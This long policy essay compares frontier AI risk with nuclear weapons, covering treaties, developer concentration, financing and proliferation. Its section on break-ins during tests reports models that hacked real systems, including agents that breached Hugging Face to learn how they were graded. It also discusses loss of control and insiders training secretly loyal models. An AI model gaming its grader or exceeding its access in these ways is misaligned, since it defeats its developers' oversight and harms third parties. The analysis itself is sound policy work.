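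Investment offers some evidence of such an effect. ABP, the largest Dutch pension fund, announced in 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, because changes in society and abroad meant they no longer fitted its policy. Other banks and funds have done the same. It is hard to tell how much of this the treaty caused, since Norway's state fund had excluded such companies long before the treaty existed. Divestment has not left the industry short of money, because its main customers are governments. ICAN estimated that the nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024.

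The treaty may also have affected what governments say. In June 2022, its members condemned all nuclear threats. That November, while Russia was threatening Ukraine, G20 leaders declared that the use or threat of use of nuclear weapons was "inadmissible". The G20 includes six of the nine nuclear-armed states. But China and India had their own reasons to restrain Russia, and Russian threats continued.

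Parke told reporters at the 2026 review conference that the treaty had directly influenced two nuclear-armed states. The week before, Britain had opened an inquiry into the treatment of its nuclear test veterans. During the conference, French deputies voted to widen compensation for test victims, including those in Algeria and French Polynesia, according to ICAN. Veterans and islanders had campaigned for such measures for decades, so the timing suggests that the treaty had an influence but does not establish it. Governments can also grant compensation much more easily than they can disarm.

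Some evidence points the other way. Germany sent observers to the treaty's first two meetings but stayed away from the third. In April 2026, it said it had to concentrate on strengthening deterrence within NATO and the EU, according to IALANA (2026), a lawyers' group that opposes nuclear weapons. ICAN's German branch called this managing the status quo instead of changing it. Since 2025, Poland, Finland and the three Baltic states have withdrawn from the landmine treaty because they fear Russia, so even a well-established stigma can weaken when governments feel threatened.

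The Arms Control Association shares the treaty's aims. Its statement to the review conference, *Our Responsibility to Do More to Address the Disarmament Deficit* (2026), credited the treaty with reinforcing the norms against nuclear threats, use and testing, but said the treaty "has not put adequate pressure on the nuclear weapon states" and is not enough by itself. The statement urged the members to press the United States, Russia and China for steps such as a freeze on the size of their forces and talks to replace New START.

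## Whether frontier AI risk rests with a few developers and governments

Countries without nuclear weapons have spent decades trying to influence the few that have them. Countries that train no frontier AI could end up in a similar position if the worst dangers come from building and testing the most capable models. If the dangers come mainly from how people use AI, these countries have more control, because each can regulate that use at home.

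### The case that risk comes with use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor of Princeton argue that the dangers of AI come mainly from its use. They divide the path from the laboratory to the economy into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, and innovation turns them into products. Adoption is a person's or firm's decision to use a product, and diffusion is the wider social process through which adoption grows. Each stage has its own speed limits, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not have sudden effects outside it.

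Narayanan and Kapoor's main historical example is electricity. It hardly showed up in productivity figures for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and working methods to benefit from it. They see a similar delay with AI. About 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but that use amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. They expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes have the most serious consequences, partly because regulators insist on caution.

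They apply the same reasoning to danger, and see AI's benefits and risks as "arising primarily from AI deployment rather than from development". A system has to perform well on minor decisions before anyone trusts it with important ones. Their example is a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before it controlled anything important.

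Narayanan and Kapoor also think nuclear war and catastrophic misalignment (a disaster caused by advanced AI acting against the intent of its developer or user) are different kinds of risk. Nuclear war could certainly happen, and more research won't remove the uncertainty about whether it will. The risk of catastrophic misalignment might turn out to be zero, so they call it speculative. They compare it to the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, and further measurements then settled the question.

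### Why they prefer the comparison with nuclear power

Narayanan and Kapoor consider the possibility of an arms race in which companies or countries might deploy AI carelessly for fear of falling behind. For accidents "due to the deployment of (otherwise benign) AI applications", they write, "the right analogy is nuclear power". They call the usual comparison with nuclear weapons "the wrong analogy". Nuclear weapons led to an arms race, but "there was no equivalent for nuclear power". Countries that ran reactors carelessly would suffer the accidents themselves, and in many countries a public backlash held the industry back.

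The essay excludes military AI, and this passage also leaves out deliberate attacks on other countries, which narrows its claim. The claim that accidents stay local is only roughly true even of reactors, since the Chernobyl accident in Ukraine also contaminated large areas of Belarus.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since clarified their argument in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), which separates deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people take much longer to change how they work. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that the economic and safety arguments are largely separate, so a reader can accept one without the other. The safety argument depends mainly on control, which means limiting what an AI system can do, whatever its aims. In a footnote, they accept that they are more likely to be wrong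 if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI.

In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, they added that AI has no physical bottleneck like enriched uranium, so rivals can catch up within months. They also wrote that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their answer to misuse therefore never depended on slow adoption. It depends on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers, and on what they call resilience, such as better security for hospitals and power grids.

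Others object to the nuclear comparison because of what it implies for policy. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or separating plutonium, so inspectors can watch for those steps. They see no equivalent in AI, because a model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a poison. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* warns that the comparison raises false hopes of controlling the spread of models. Both are good reasons not to copy the NPT, but a technology that is hard to contain can still be most dangerous, for now, in the hands of whoever has the best version.

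### Harm before the first customer

The opposing view is that some harms need only one developer and one model. A company could train a model, run thousands of copies on its own computers and have them write code or do research. If those copies escaped control, or if someone inside the company misused them, the damage could begin before any customer used the model.

*AI 2027* (2025), by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and colleagues, describes a scenario in which a leading company uses its best AI to speed up its own research and keeps its strongest models in-house for months. Alexander considers recursive self-improvement central to his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They reply that a better technical design can't remove the obstacles outside the laboratory.

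Some people who build frontier AI share the worry. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes an essay by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the resignation of Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher. Coxon feared that laboratories were racing to build self-improving systems nobody could control, and thought things could be out of control by the end of 2027. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has called on the industry to "pace the frontier". These people know more about unreleased models than outsiders do, but their forecasts are personal judgements.

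The journalist Derek Thompson takes a position between the two camps. Kapoor and Narayanan write in their reply that Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks AI's capabilities can surprise even its developers. He would let the government stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous.

Much of the disagreement depends on what counts as deployment. A company that uses a model on its own computers has arguably deployed it, in which case Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about where risk arises is still true. But the claim is then much less reassuring, because they take comfort from diffusion being slow and giving many people a chance to intervene, and neither is true when the developer is the only user.

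### How many developers there are

Frontier AI has three developers on the strictest count and perhaps ten on a generous one. In November 2026, the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google as the three best available. A generous count could add Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which joined those three companies in an agreement with the White House, and Chinese companies such as Moonshot and Alibaba, which are some months behind. Klyman and Piliero call the AI industry decentralised and note that firms built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 while governments built two, but a notable model can be far from the frontier.

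Computing power is concentrated too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), from the research group Epoch AI, found that the United States had about 75 per cent of the performance in its dataset and China 15 per cent. Their combined share of about 90 per cent is slightly higher than the American and Russian share of the world's stockpiled warheads (83 per cent). The dataset covered only 10 to 20 per cent of the world total, so these shares are rough.

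Governments own all nuclear warheads, but companies owned 80 per cent of the computing power in Epoch's data in 2025, up from 40 per cent in 2019. A government may therefore know less about the most capable AI on its territory than about its own weapons.

Developers also have more capable models than the ones they release. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model and withdrew three a day later because of a sign error, according to Retraction Watch. Outsiders usually learn about this kind of use only when a company decides to announce the results.

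### Break-ins during tests

In the summer of 2026, several developers disclosed that their models had broken into real computer systems during tests. Anthropic described four such incidents in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had given the models access to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests, according to CNN and The Indian Express.

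*The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) describes the best-known case, in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks largely on their own) got access to the internet. The agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find out how OpenAI was grading them.

The barrier between a test and the outside world failed in the 2026 tests, as it had in NORAD's false alarm of November 1979. The models faced real systems that they had been led to treat as imaginary, while the NORAD officers had faced a simulated attack that looked real.

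Testing itself caused these break-ins, and none came from a customer using a model. They expose a weakness in the paperclip argument, which assumes that a system can fail its early tests safely.

Kapoor and Narayanan accept much of this. They say their original essay paid too little attention to "safety risks that arise during development and evaluation". They also admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

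They still see the incidents mainly as failures of security. They think methods that already existed would have prevented the Hugging Face attack. They also expect dangers to grow gradually enough for society to react, and the incidents fit this expectation because the public learned about the agents while they were still bad at hiding their actions and far from causing serious harm. They want companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they want more investment in controlling agents. Many AI safety researchers instead see the incidents as failures of alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as their developers intend, and expect these failures to get worse as agents learn to reason covertly.

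The incidents don't show which side is right about the future. The damage was small, but agents that hid their actions well would be missing from the record. At least four developers had such incidents within months of each other, so one company's carelessness probably doesn't fully explain them.

### A discovery that few people know

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says that they told the US government first. It names no algorithms and gives no methods. The companies saw no immediate threat to the public and said that newer American standards designed to resist quantum computers were unaffected.

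Other people learned about the problem in stages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, had already noted two statements earlier that week, one from three US government bodies and one from eight companies, including Apple and Microsoft. Both called for a rapid move to the newer standards. The Record reported that the United States had briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Most other governments and most people who run the affected systems have to act on this advice without knowing what the flaw is.

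This case looks more like the nuclear pattern than any of the other evidence so far. Two companies and at least two governments know about a capability that could affect people everywhere, and that capability would exist even if offices had never adopted chatbots. The people at risk are those who rely on encryption, which billions of people adopted long ago. A country with no AI industry could therefore be as exposed as the United States, much as a country without reactors or bombs could starve after a nuclear war.

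The parallel has limits. Nobody is known to have used the weaknesses in an attack, and the companies warned a government instead of exploiting them. A mathematical method can fit in a document, so it is easier to copy than a warhead, which takes fissile material and a factory. Two companies reached the discovery separately, so a third may do the same. Mowshowitz thinks some of AI's new capabilities could have terrifying consequences if American companies that keep their models closed did not have a large lead.

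The discovery also fits a more recent claim by Narayanan and Kapoor. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that there is a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and on open-ended ones. In their first experiments, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that frontier agents wrote. But it is often possible to check whether an attack on a code works, so AI could become dangerous in cryptography while still poor at running a research programme.

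### Which risks need wide adoption

"AI risk" covers several dangers, and slow adoption protects against some of them much better than others.

| Risk | Who needs to have the model | How much slow adoption helps |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | One developer | Little at the start, though it may limit the damage |
| Seizure of power by insiders | A few people in a company or government | Little, unless it keeps AI out of the armed forces and civil service |
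| Misuse by outsiders | One attacker with access | Little; limits on access and stronger defences matter more |
| Job loss | Many employers | A great deal |

Loss of control can begin in a laboratory, as the test incidents showed on a small scale, but how much harm it could do also depends on how widely AI has been adopted. An escaped agent could do more damage if AI already ran power grids and banks. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves mention in their essay the danger of a single agent controlling almost every consumer device.

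*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, explains how insiders might use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse to take part. If AI could do their work, a leader would need fewer willing people, and someone inside a developer might secretly train a model to be personally loyal to them. An American president still depends on crews to carry out an order to use nuclear weapons, which is a weak but real check. An AI-enabled coup would need AI in a few powerful institutions and could happen while most businesses barely used it.

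Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about concentrated power, and see it as a reason to make capable AI more widely available. They think restricting it to a few trusted developers would reduce the danger from outsiders but increase the danger from insiders. This is a serious objection to treating AI like fissile material. In making it, they also concede that the number of people who control the best models matters, regardless of adoption.

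Misuse by outsiders is closer to nuclear proliferation. An attacker needs access to a model, and could use a publicly released one, steal one or download an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) are available to anyone. A biological attack would also require materials, equipment and practical skill, so Kapoor and Narayanan would put defences at those later steps, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

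The argument about diffusion applies best to job loss, because a model can't displace many workers until many employers have reorganised their work around it.

The other risks need not depend directly on how widely AI is adopted. Suppose each of three developers had a 0.1 per cent chance a year of causing a catastrophe through its internal work. The combined risk would be about 0.3 per cent a year, whether 5 or 90 per cent of offices used AI. The 0.1 per cent figure is invented, and Narayanan and Kapoor think such probabilities have no sound basis. Adoption could still change the risk indirectly, because paying customers help to fund the next model.

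### Who decides

American law gives the president sole authority to order a nuclear launch. An AI company's leaders decide whether to release a model. Several bills before Congress would let the government block dangerous models, but none had become law by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*. Nobody can recall a launched missile, but a company can take weeks over a release and can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers.

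But the company makes other decisions that matter besides release, including what to do with a model beforehand, which computers the model can reach, and whom to tell about dangerous discoveries. The break-ins during the 2026 tests were more like the accidents and false alarms of nuclear history than a deliberate launch. Nobody ordered them, so a rule about who may approve a release would not have prevented them.

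Jason Matheny, a former White House official quoted by Klyman and Piliero, wants an AI equivalent of the permissive action link, the coded lock on a nuclear weapon. Americans shared that technology with the Soviet Union because each side was safer if the other had it. An AI lock, like the nuclear one, would presumably not stop the leaders who hold the codes.

Outside evaluators have recently become able to see more of what happens inside the companies. In October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, access much like an employee's. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR and three other organisations. The four organisations publish independently, although OpenAI can remove confidential information and ask for delays. These arrangements partly address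 a concern in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their staff will have the access that safety research needs.

Like IAEA inspectors, these evaluators can report a problem but can't stop it. But their position is weaker because they get their access from the companies they examine, while the inspectors' access rests on international agreements.

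The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, is voluntary too. The administration calls all AI "Super Intelligence". Reuters reported on 3 December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January 2027. The auditors could matter a great deal if those standards cover testing and internal use as well as products for sale.

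### Countries without a frontier developer

António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had earlier proposed an agency for AI modelled on the IAEA. Al Jazeera reported that on 23 November 2026 he called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework with independent oversight for managing AI's risks, though he can't require them to do so.

Two weeks earlier, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web. The Paris Call did better than the nuclear ban treaty in one respect, because Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, while none of the nine nuclear-armed states has signed the treaty. But Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call, and neither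 did the United States or China, which together have most of the computing power.

Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from two older agreements that limit what states do without banning what they own. The Outer Space Treaty makes governments responsible for their companies' activities in space. Under a similar rule for AI, a country whose systems were attacked by a foreign company's model could complain to that company's government. The American-Soviet agreement on incidents at sea requires advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres, and an AI equivalent could require notice before a large training run. Both rules would leave other countries better off than they are now, but only if the United States and China agreed to them.

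## Whether commercial AI pays for frontier development as reactors never paid for warheads

Taxpayers pay for nuclear weapons, and sales of electricity from reactors have contributed very little. Frontier AI developers get much of their money from customers, and most of the rest from investors who expect more customers later. If customers adopted AI slowly, developers might therefore have less to spend on the next model, whereas a country that closed all its power reactors would still have its warheads.

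### Who pays for warheads

The nine nuclear-armed states spent a record $118.8 billion on their arsenals in 2025, up 19 per cent from 2024, according to estimates from the campaign group ICAN. ExchangeMonitor's *U.S., other powers increased spending on nuclear weapons in 2025* (2026) puts the American share at $69.2 billion, more than the other eight states combined. China came second with $13.5 billion, according to Middle East Online's *US leads record rise in spending on nuclear arsenals*.

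In the United States, the money for nuclear weapons comes from the national defense budget, which covers both the Pentagon's missiles, submarines and bombers and the National Nuclear Security Administration's warheads. Britain and France also pay for their weapons through their defense budgets. Russia is harder to judge because one state company, Rosatom, both makes warheads and sells reactors abroad. The Russian state pays for the warheads as defense orders, but the details are secret, so outsiders can't rule out that Rosatom's civilian profits cover some of the cost.

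Early on, the weapons programmes helped civilian nuclear power more than the reverse. The United States built its first enrichment plants for bombs and later used them to enrich uranium for power companies. The most common type of power reactor grew out of a reactor the US Navy developed for submarines.

### Calder Hall, tritium and submarine skills

Calder Hall, which opened in north-west England in 1956, was the first nuclear power station to supply a public grid on a large scale. Britain built its four reactors mainly to make plutonium for bombs, and the electricity was a by-product. The station could generate about 200 megawatts. If it ran 80 per cent of the time, selling electricity at $100 per megawatt-hour, it would earn about $140 million a year today, while Britain's nuclear weapons cost more than $10 billion a year.

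The Soviet Union had similar reactors in Siberia, which heated nearby cities while making plutonium. Russia stopped using their plutonium for weapons in the 1990s, but the city of Zheleznogorsk needed the heat, so the last reactor ran until 2010 and kept making plutonium that could be used in bombs.

This kind of link still exists in the United States. Most modern warheads use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that makes the explosion more powerful. Half of it decays in about 12 years, so the arsenal needs a steady supply. Since 2003, the Tennessee Valley Authority has put rods containing lithium into a power reactor at Watts Bar, where neutrons turn some of the lithium into tritium. The weapons programme pays the power station for this service. The government ran a reactor of its own to make tritium until 1988, and the arrangement saves it from having to do so again.

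Phil Johnstone and Andy Stirling, who study energy policy at the University of Sussex, argue that a less visible link matters more, which is that Britain supports expensive new power stations partly because its nuclear submarines need the same engineers, suppliers and research centres. If so, electricity customers pay part of the navy's costs through their bills. Johnstone and Stirling point out that Rolls-Royce, which makes the submarines' reactors, has promoted small civilian reactors as a way to spare the defence ministry the cost of maintaining these skills. President Macron said in 2020 that France could not have either civilian or military nuclear technology without the other.

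These statements are good evidence that officials value the link, but they don't show how much money it is worth. The link also concerns the reactors that drive submarines more than the warheads they carry. Britain has kept building nuclear submarines without opening a new nuclear power station since 1995, and Israel and North Korea made their weapons without any nuclear power stations. The link makes "never" in this section's title slightly too strong, but none of the nine states needed electricity customers to pay for its arsenal.

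### What AI customers pay for

Commercial AI works as a loop. Customers pay for a model, and the developer uses their money, together with investors' money, to rent or buy chips. The developer uses the chips to train a better model, which attracts more customers. How customers use the model also shows the developer what to improve.

*OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) reports revenue and adjusted results for two of the leading developers in the third quarter of 2026. These figures show how much of their costs the developers cover with customers' payments, though the adjusted results leave out some costs, such as paying staff in shares.

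| July to September 2026 | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $10 billion | $17 billion |
| Adjusted operating result | Loss of $10.9 billion | Profit of about $2.5 billion |
| Operating result | Loss of $13.5 billion | Loss of $0.6 billion |
| Computing costs | About $12.5 billion | Nearly $10 billion |

*OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) gives the Financial Times figure for OpenAI's operating loss. OpenAI's computing cost is a quarter of the $50 billion it planned to spend in 2026. Anthropic's computing cost comes from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic's revenue includes sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some such sales.

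On the adjusted figures, customers covered about 48 per cent of OpenAI's costs and all of Anthropic's. Anthropic reached this point only recently. In 2025 it had an operating loss of more than $8 billion, according to Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*. At the end of that year it earned less than 70 cents for every dollar it spent on computing, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned just over two dollars, as Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, explains. (The S-1 is the document that an American company files before selling shares to the public.)

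AI companies can earn high revenue without wide adoption. About 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by usage, often for writing software (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). About 11,900 of its business customers each bring in more than $100,000 a year. Its five largest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). A few thousand companies that use AI heavily could therefore pay for a lot of frontier development even if hospitals, courts and factories barely used it.

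### How future customers pay for today's chips

Developers also spend money they expect to recover from future customers. In November 2025, Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in computing infrastructure, when its annualised revenue (its current rate of sales, extended over a year) was less than $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) links nearly $50 billion of debt to this plan.

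About $34.5 billion of the debt was for chips. Investors lent it to a company set up to buy the chips and lease them to Anthropic for five years, and Anthropic's payments repay the lenders. If Anthropic stops paying, the lenders can recover some of their money by selling the chips. Broadcom, which profits from making the chips, has promised to cover part of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt. Investors lent the other $4.5 billion without that promise, at 8.5 per cent interest, compared with 5.75 per cent on the largest protected part.

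Loans for five data centres added another $15.2 billion, with similar support from Google. Investors arranged much of the $50 billion before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026, so the lenders were betting that future customers, rather than existing ones, would pay for the chips.

The largest cloud companies are making the same bet with their own money. In April, *AI's compute wars* (Axios, 2026) put their expected 2026 capital spending on AI at nearly $700 billion, almost six times what the nine nuclear-armed states spend on their arsenals. Most of these companies have older businesses, such as advertising and online shopping, that could support them through a few bad years. But Epoch AI found in June that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations within months, after which they would have to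 use savings or borrow.

### How much computing goes into the next model

AI companies use some of the chips that customers pay for to answer customers' requests (inference), and the rest for the research and training that lead to new models. Epoch AI has estimated this split for three cases.

| | Research and training | Serving customers | Share for research and training |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
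| OpenAI, 2025 | About $8 billion | About $8 billion | About 50% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |

The 2024 estimate relies on documents that OpenAI showed investors before the year ended, and Epoch AI had to assume how the company spread its research costs over time. The 2025 split for OpenAI comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and the dollar amounts were calculated by applying that split to a reported total of $16 billion. Even with these uncertainties, at least half of the computing in each case went into future models.

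Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $500 million in 2024 on the final training of models it released, or a tenth of its research and training budget. Most of the rest went on experiments and other research. A developer that lost most of its budget could therefore still afford a large training run, but it would have less money for the research that helps it decide what to train.

GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, is an example of how much frontier development a popular model can pay for. From August to December, OpenAI took in about $6 billion from all its products and spent about $4 billion on the computing to serve them, according to Epoch AI (2026). That left about $2 billion for staff, marketing and all its research. If OpenAI had split its computing evenly between research and serving, the research computing alone would have cost another $4 billion.

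Developers get information as well as money from customers. They can see where a model fails, which products people return to and whether a coding agent's changes work. But this information helps further development less than the revenue does. OpenAI and Anthropic do not train on business customers' data by default, and businesses now provide most of their revenue. Developers could also probably learn many of the same lessons from fewer users.

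Customers may also use a smaller share of the chips in future. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, written in 2025, projects that a leading company will use only about a fifth of its computing for outside customers once AI does much of the company's research.

### If customer revenue halved

A hypothetical developer has $60 billion in annual revenue, close to the size of the two companies above. It spends $20 billion a year on computing to serve customers, $30 billion on computing for research and training, and $20 billion on staff and everything else. Then its revenue halves because customers use its models half as much.

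| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 60 | 30 |
| Computing to serve customers | 20 | 10 |
| Staff and other costs | 20 | 20 |
| Left for research and training | 20 | 0 |
| Cost of the same research and training | 30 | 30 |
| Needed from elsewhere | 10 | 30 |

If revenue halves, customers no longer contribute anything to the next model, because the developer still has to pay its staff. To keep research at the same level, it has to raise $30 billion a year from other sources instead of $10 billion.

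With savings of $120 billion, the imaginary developer could cover a gap of $30 billion a year for four years. Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments in 2026 after raising money in May, according to Tully. If the developer belonged to a large technology company responsible for a fifth of the $700 billion in capital spending, the parent could cover the gap with about 21 per cent of its capital budget. For the US government, $30 billion would be 43 per cent of what it spent on nuclear weapons in 2025.

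Growth is much harder to fund. OpenAI planned to triple its spending on computing in 2026, and Anthropic's has been growing about fourfold a year. If the imaginary developer's research and training costs tripled each year while revenue stayed flat, it would need $30 billion, $90 billion and then $270 billion. The savings would run out after two years. The third year's bill would be nearly four times American spending on nuclear weapons and more than a third of the big technology companies' capital spending.

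Anthropic has agreed to about $630 billion of computing deals and cannot cancel 70 per cent of them by value, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. If the developer in the example had to keep paying for all its chips after losing customers, it would need $40 billion a year and its savings would last three years. But half the chips that used to serve customers would be idle, and its researchers could use them. That would increase computing for research and training by a third, so losing customers could speed up frontier research for a while.

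### Spending ahead of revenue

OpenAI is the best evidence that frontier development can continue without enough paying customers. It is on track to use up $45 billion in cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026) reports that OpenAI's planned spending on computing also grew, from about $600 billion in a February forecast to $856 billion in July.

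But investors accept these losses because they expect revenue from customers to cover them eventually, so they could withdraw their support if adoption fell short. According to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), OpenAI reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Radar Digital's *OpenAI expects to burn US$ 45 billion in cash in 2026* (2026) says the company has since cut its fundraising target to $20 billion, less than half of the cash it expects to use in a year. Radar Digital connects the cut with slowing sales, although OpenAI's revenue had just grown by almost half in one quarter. If that explanation is right, investors are reacting to revenue that fell short of their expectations, even though the business is growing quickly.

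Chinese developers are better evidence that the loop between revenue and frontier development is weak. The six leading Chinese AI companies earn only about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together, according to Epoch AI, yet the best Chinese models are only months behind. This is partly because following costs less than leading, since the leader has already paid for the failed experiments. The Chinese example therefore doesn't show that a company could stay at the frontier on so little revenue.

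### Could governments pay instead?

A government that saw frontier AI as a weapon could pay for it as it pays for warheads. The Manhattan Project had no customers and cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, more than $30 billion in today's money. The United States spends more on its nuclear arsenal in a year than OpenAI planned to spend on computing in 2026. A state could also take over chips that companies had already bought.

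States could probably keep one or two frontier projects going, but they would struggle to replace the whole industry's investment or match the growth of recent years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) forecasts that capital spending on AI will approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, or about 3 per cent of the American economy. That is roughly the size of the US defense budget. A government would not need to match all of this spending, since much of the computing it pays for does other work, such as choosing advertisements. But a government programme would still depend on chips and factories that exist because commercial customers wanted them.

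### Whether selling to the public makes developers careful

Unlike weapons laboratories, commercial AI developers have to answer to investors and customers. Anthropic's filing has about 94 pages of risks. In it, Nolan reports, the company tells investors that its models got into outside systems during security tests and that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who turned out to be breaking its rules. No nuclear-armed state has to publish a similar account of its warheads. Investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing, and customers can leave after a serious failure.

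This scrutiny has limits. Investors mainly want to know what could cost the company money, so a danger to outsiders concerns them less if the company would never have to pay for it. Anthropic had also revealed the break-ins before it filed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He takes it to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the rest of the industry does too.

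Competition for customers can also push developers to hurry. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computing than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, partly because market pressure left no time for a longer effort. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, Anthropic's central business plan is to have AI improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. Such work could cause harm before any customer is involved. Commerce lets outsiders learn more about frontier developers, but it also gives those developers a reason to take the risks that most worry their critics.

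### What slow adoption would change

If frontier development depends heavily on customers, slow adoption would give the world more time. Slower growth in a developer's computing would matter more than a one-time cut. When computing triples every year, halving it once delays the developer by about seven and a half months. If a dangerous capability needs nine times today's computing, the developer would reach it in two years at that rate, but in about five and a half years if weak sales slowed growth to 50 per cent a year.

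Either delay could be shorter because researchers keep finding ways to do more with the same computing power. Epoch AI points out that developers could keep adding chips for years even if their spending stopped growing, and could train new models on a fixed amount of computing power. A shortage of money might also make developers less careful, if they cut safety work or looked for military contracts.

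If frontier development depends only weakly on commercial revenue, slow adoption would do little to reduce the risk from frontier AI. Rich parent companies or governments would keep funding it, and the public would have less experience of what the models could do. OpenAI and Anthropic would probably suffer most from a lack of customers, while Google could keep funding its laboratory from advertising. The number of frontier developers might fall without making the remaining ones any safer.

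The figures for 2026 suggest that frontier AI depends heavily on customers to grow, but much less to stay at its present level. The slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor describe could therefore delay new dangers that need far more computing than developers have today. It would offer little protection from existing models, or from any that developers could build with the money and chips they already have.

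## How long advanced AI capability stays with its developers

Money affects how fast developers can build a more capable model, but not how long they alone have it. Nuclear weapons have stayed with nine states partly because every bomb needs kilograms of fissile material, which takes years to produce and cannot be copied. If AI needs nothing comparable, a dangerous capability could soon spread from a few developers to many other people.

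### Looking for AI's fissile material

An AI equivalent of fissile material would be something that every dangerous system needs, that few organisations can make and that inspectors can track. The table compares four candidates.

| Input | Why it is scarce | Why it limits spread less than fissile material |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Few companies can make them | Companies buy, rent and resell them worldwide, and a given capability needs fewer each year |
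| Electricity | Large data centres need as much as a city | Every country already has a supply |
| Skilled staff | Few people have trained a frontier model | They can change jobs and take their knowledge with them |
| Model weights | At first, only the developer has them | Copying them costs almost nothing |

Advanced chips are the closest equivalent in AI to the fissile material needed for nuclear weapons. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* argues that computing power is the key to AI progress. Taiwan's TSMC makes most of the chips that frontier developers use, with machines that only the Dutch company ASML can supply. This concentration gives governments an obvious place to apply controls, and the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022.

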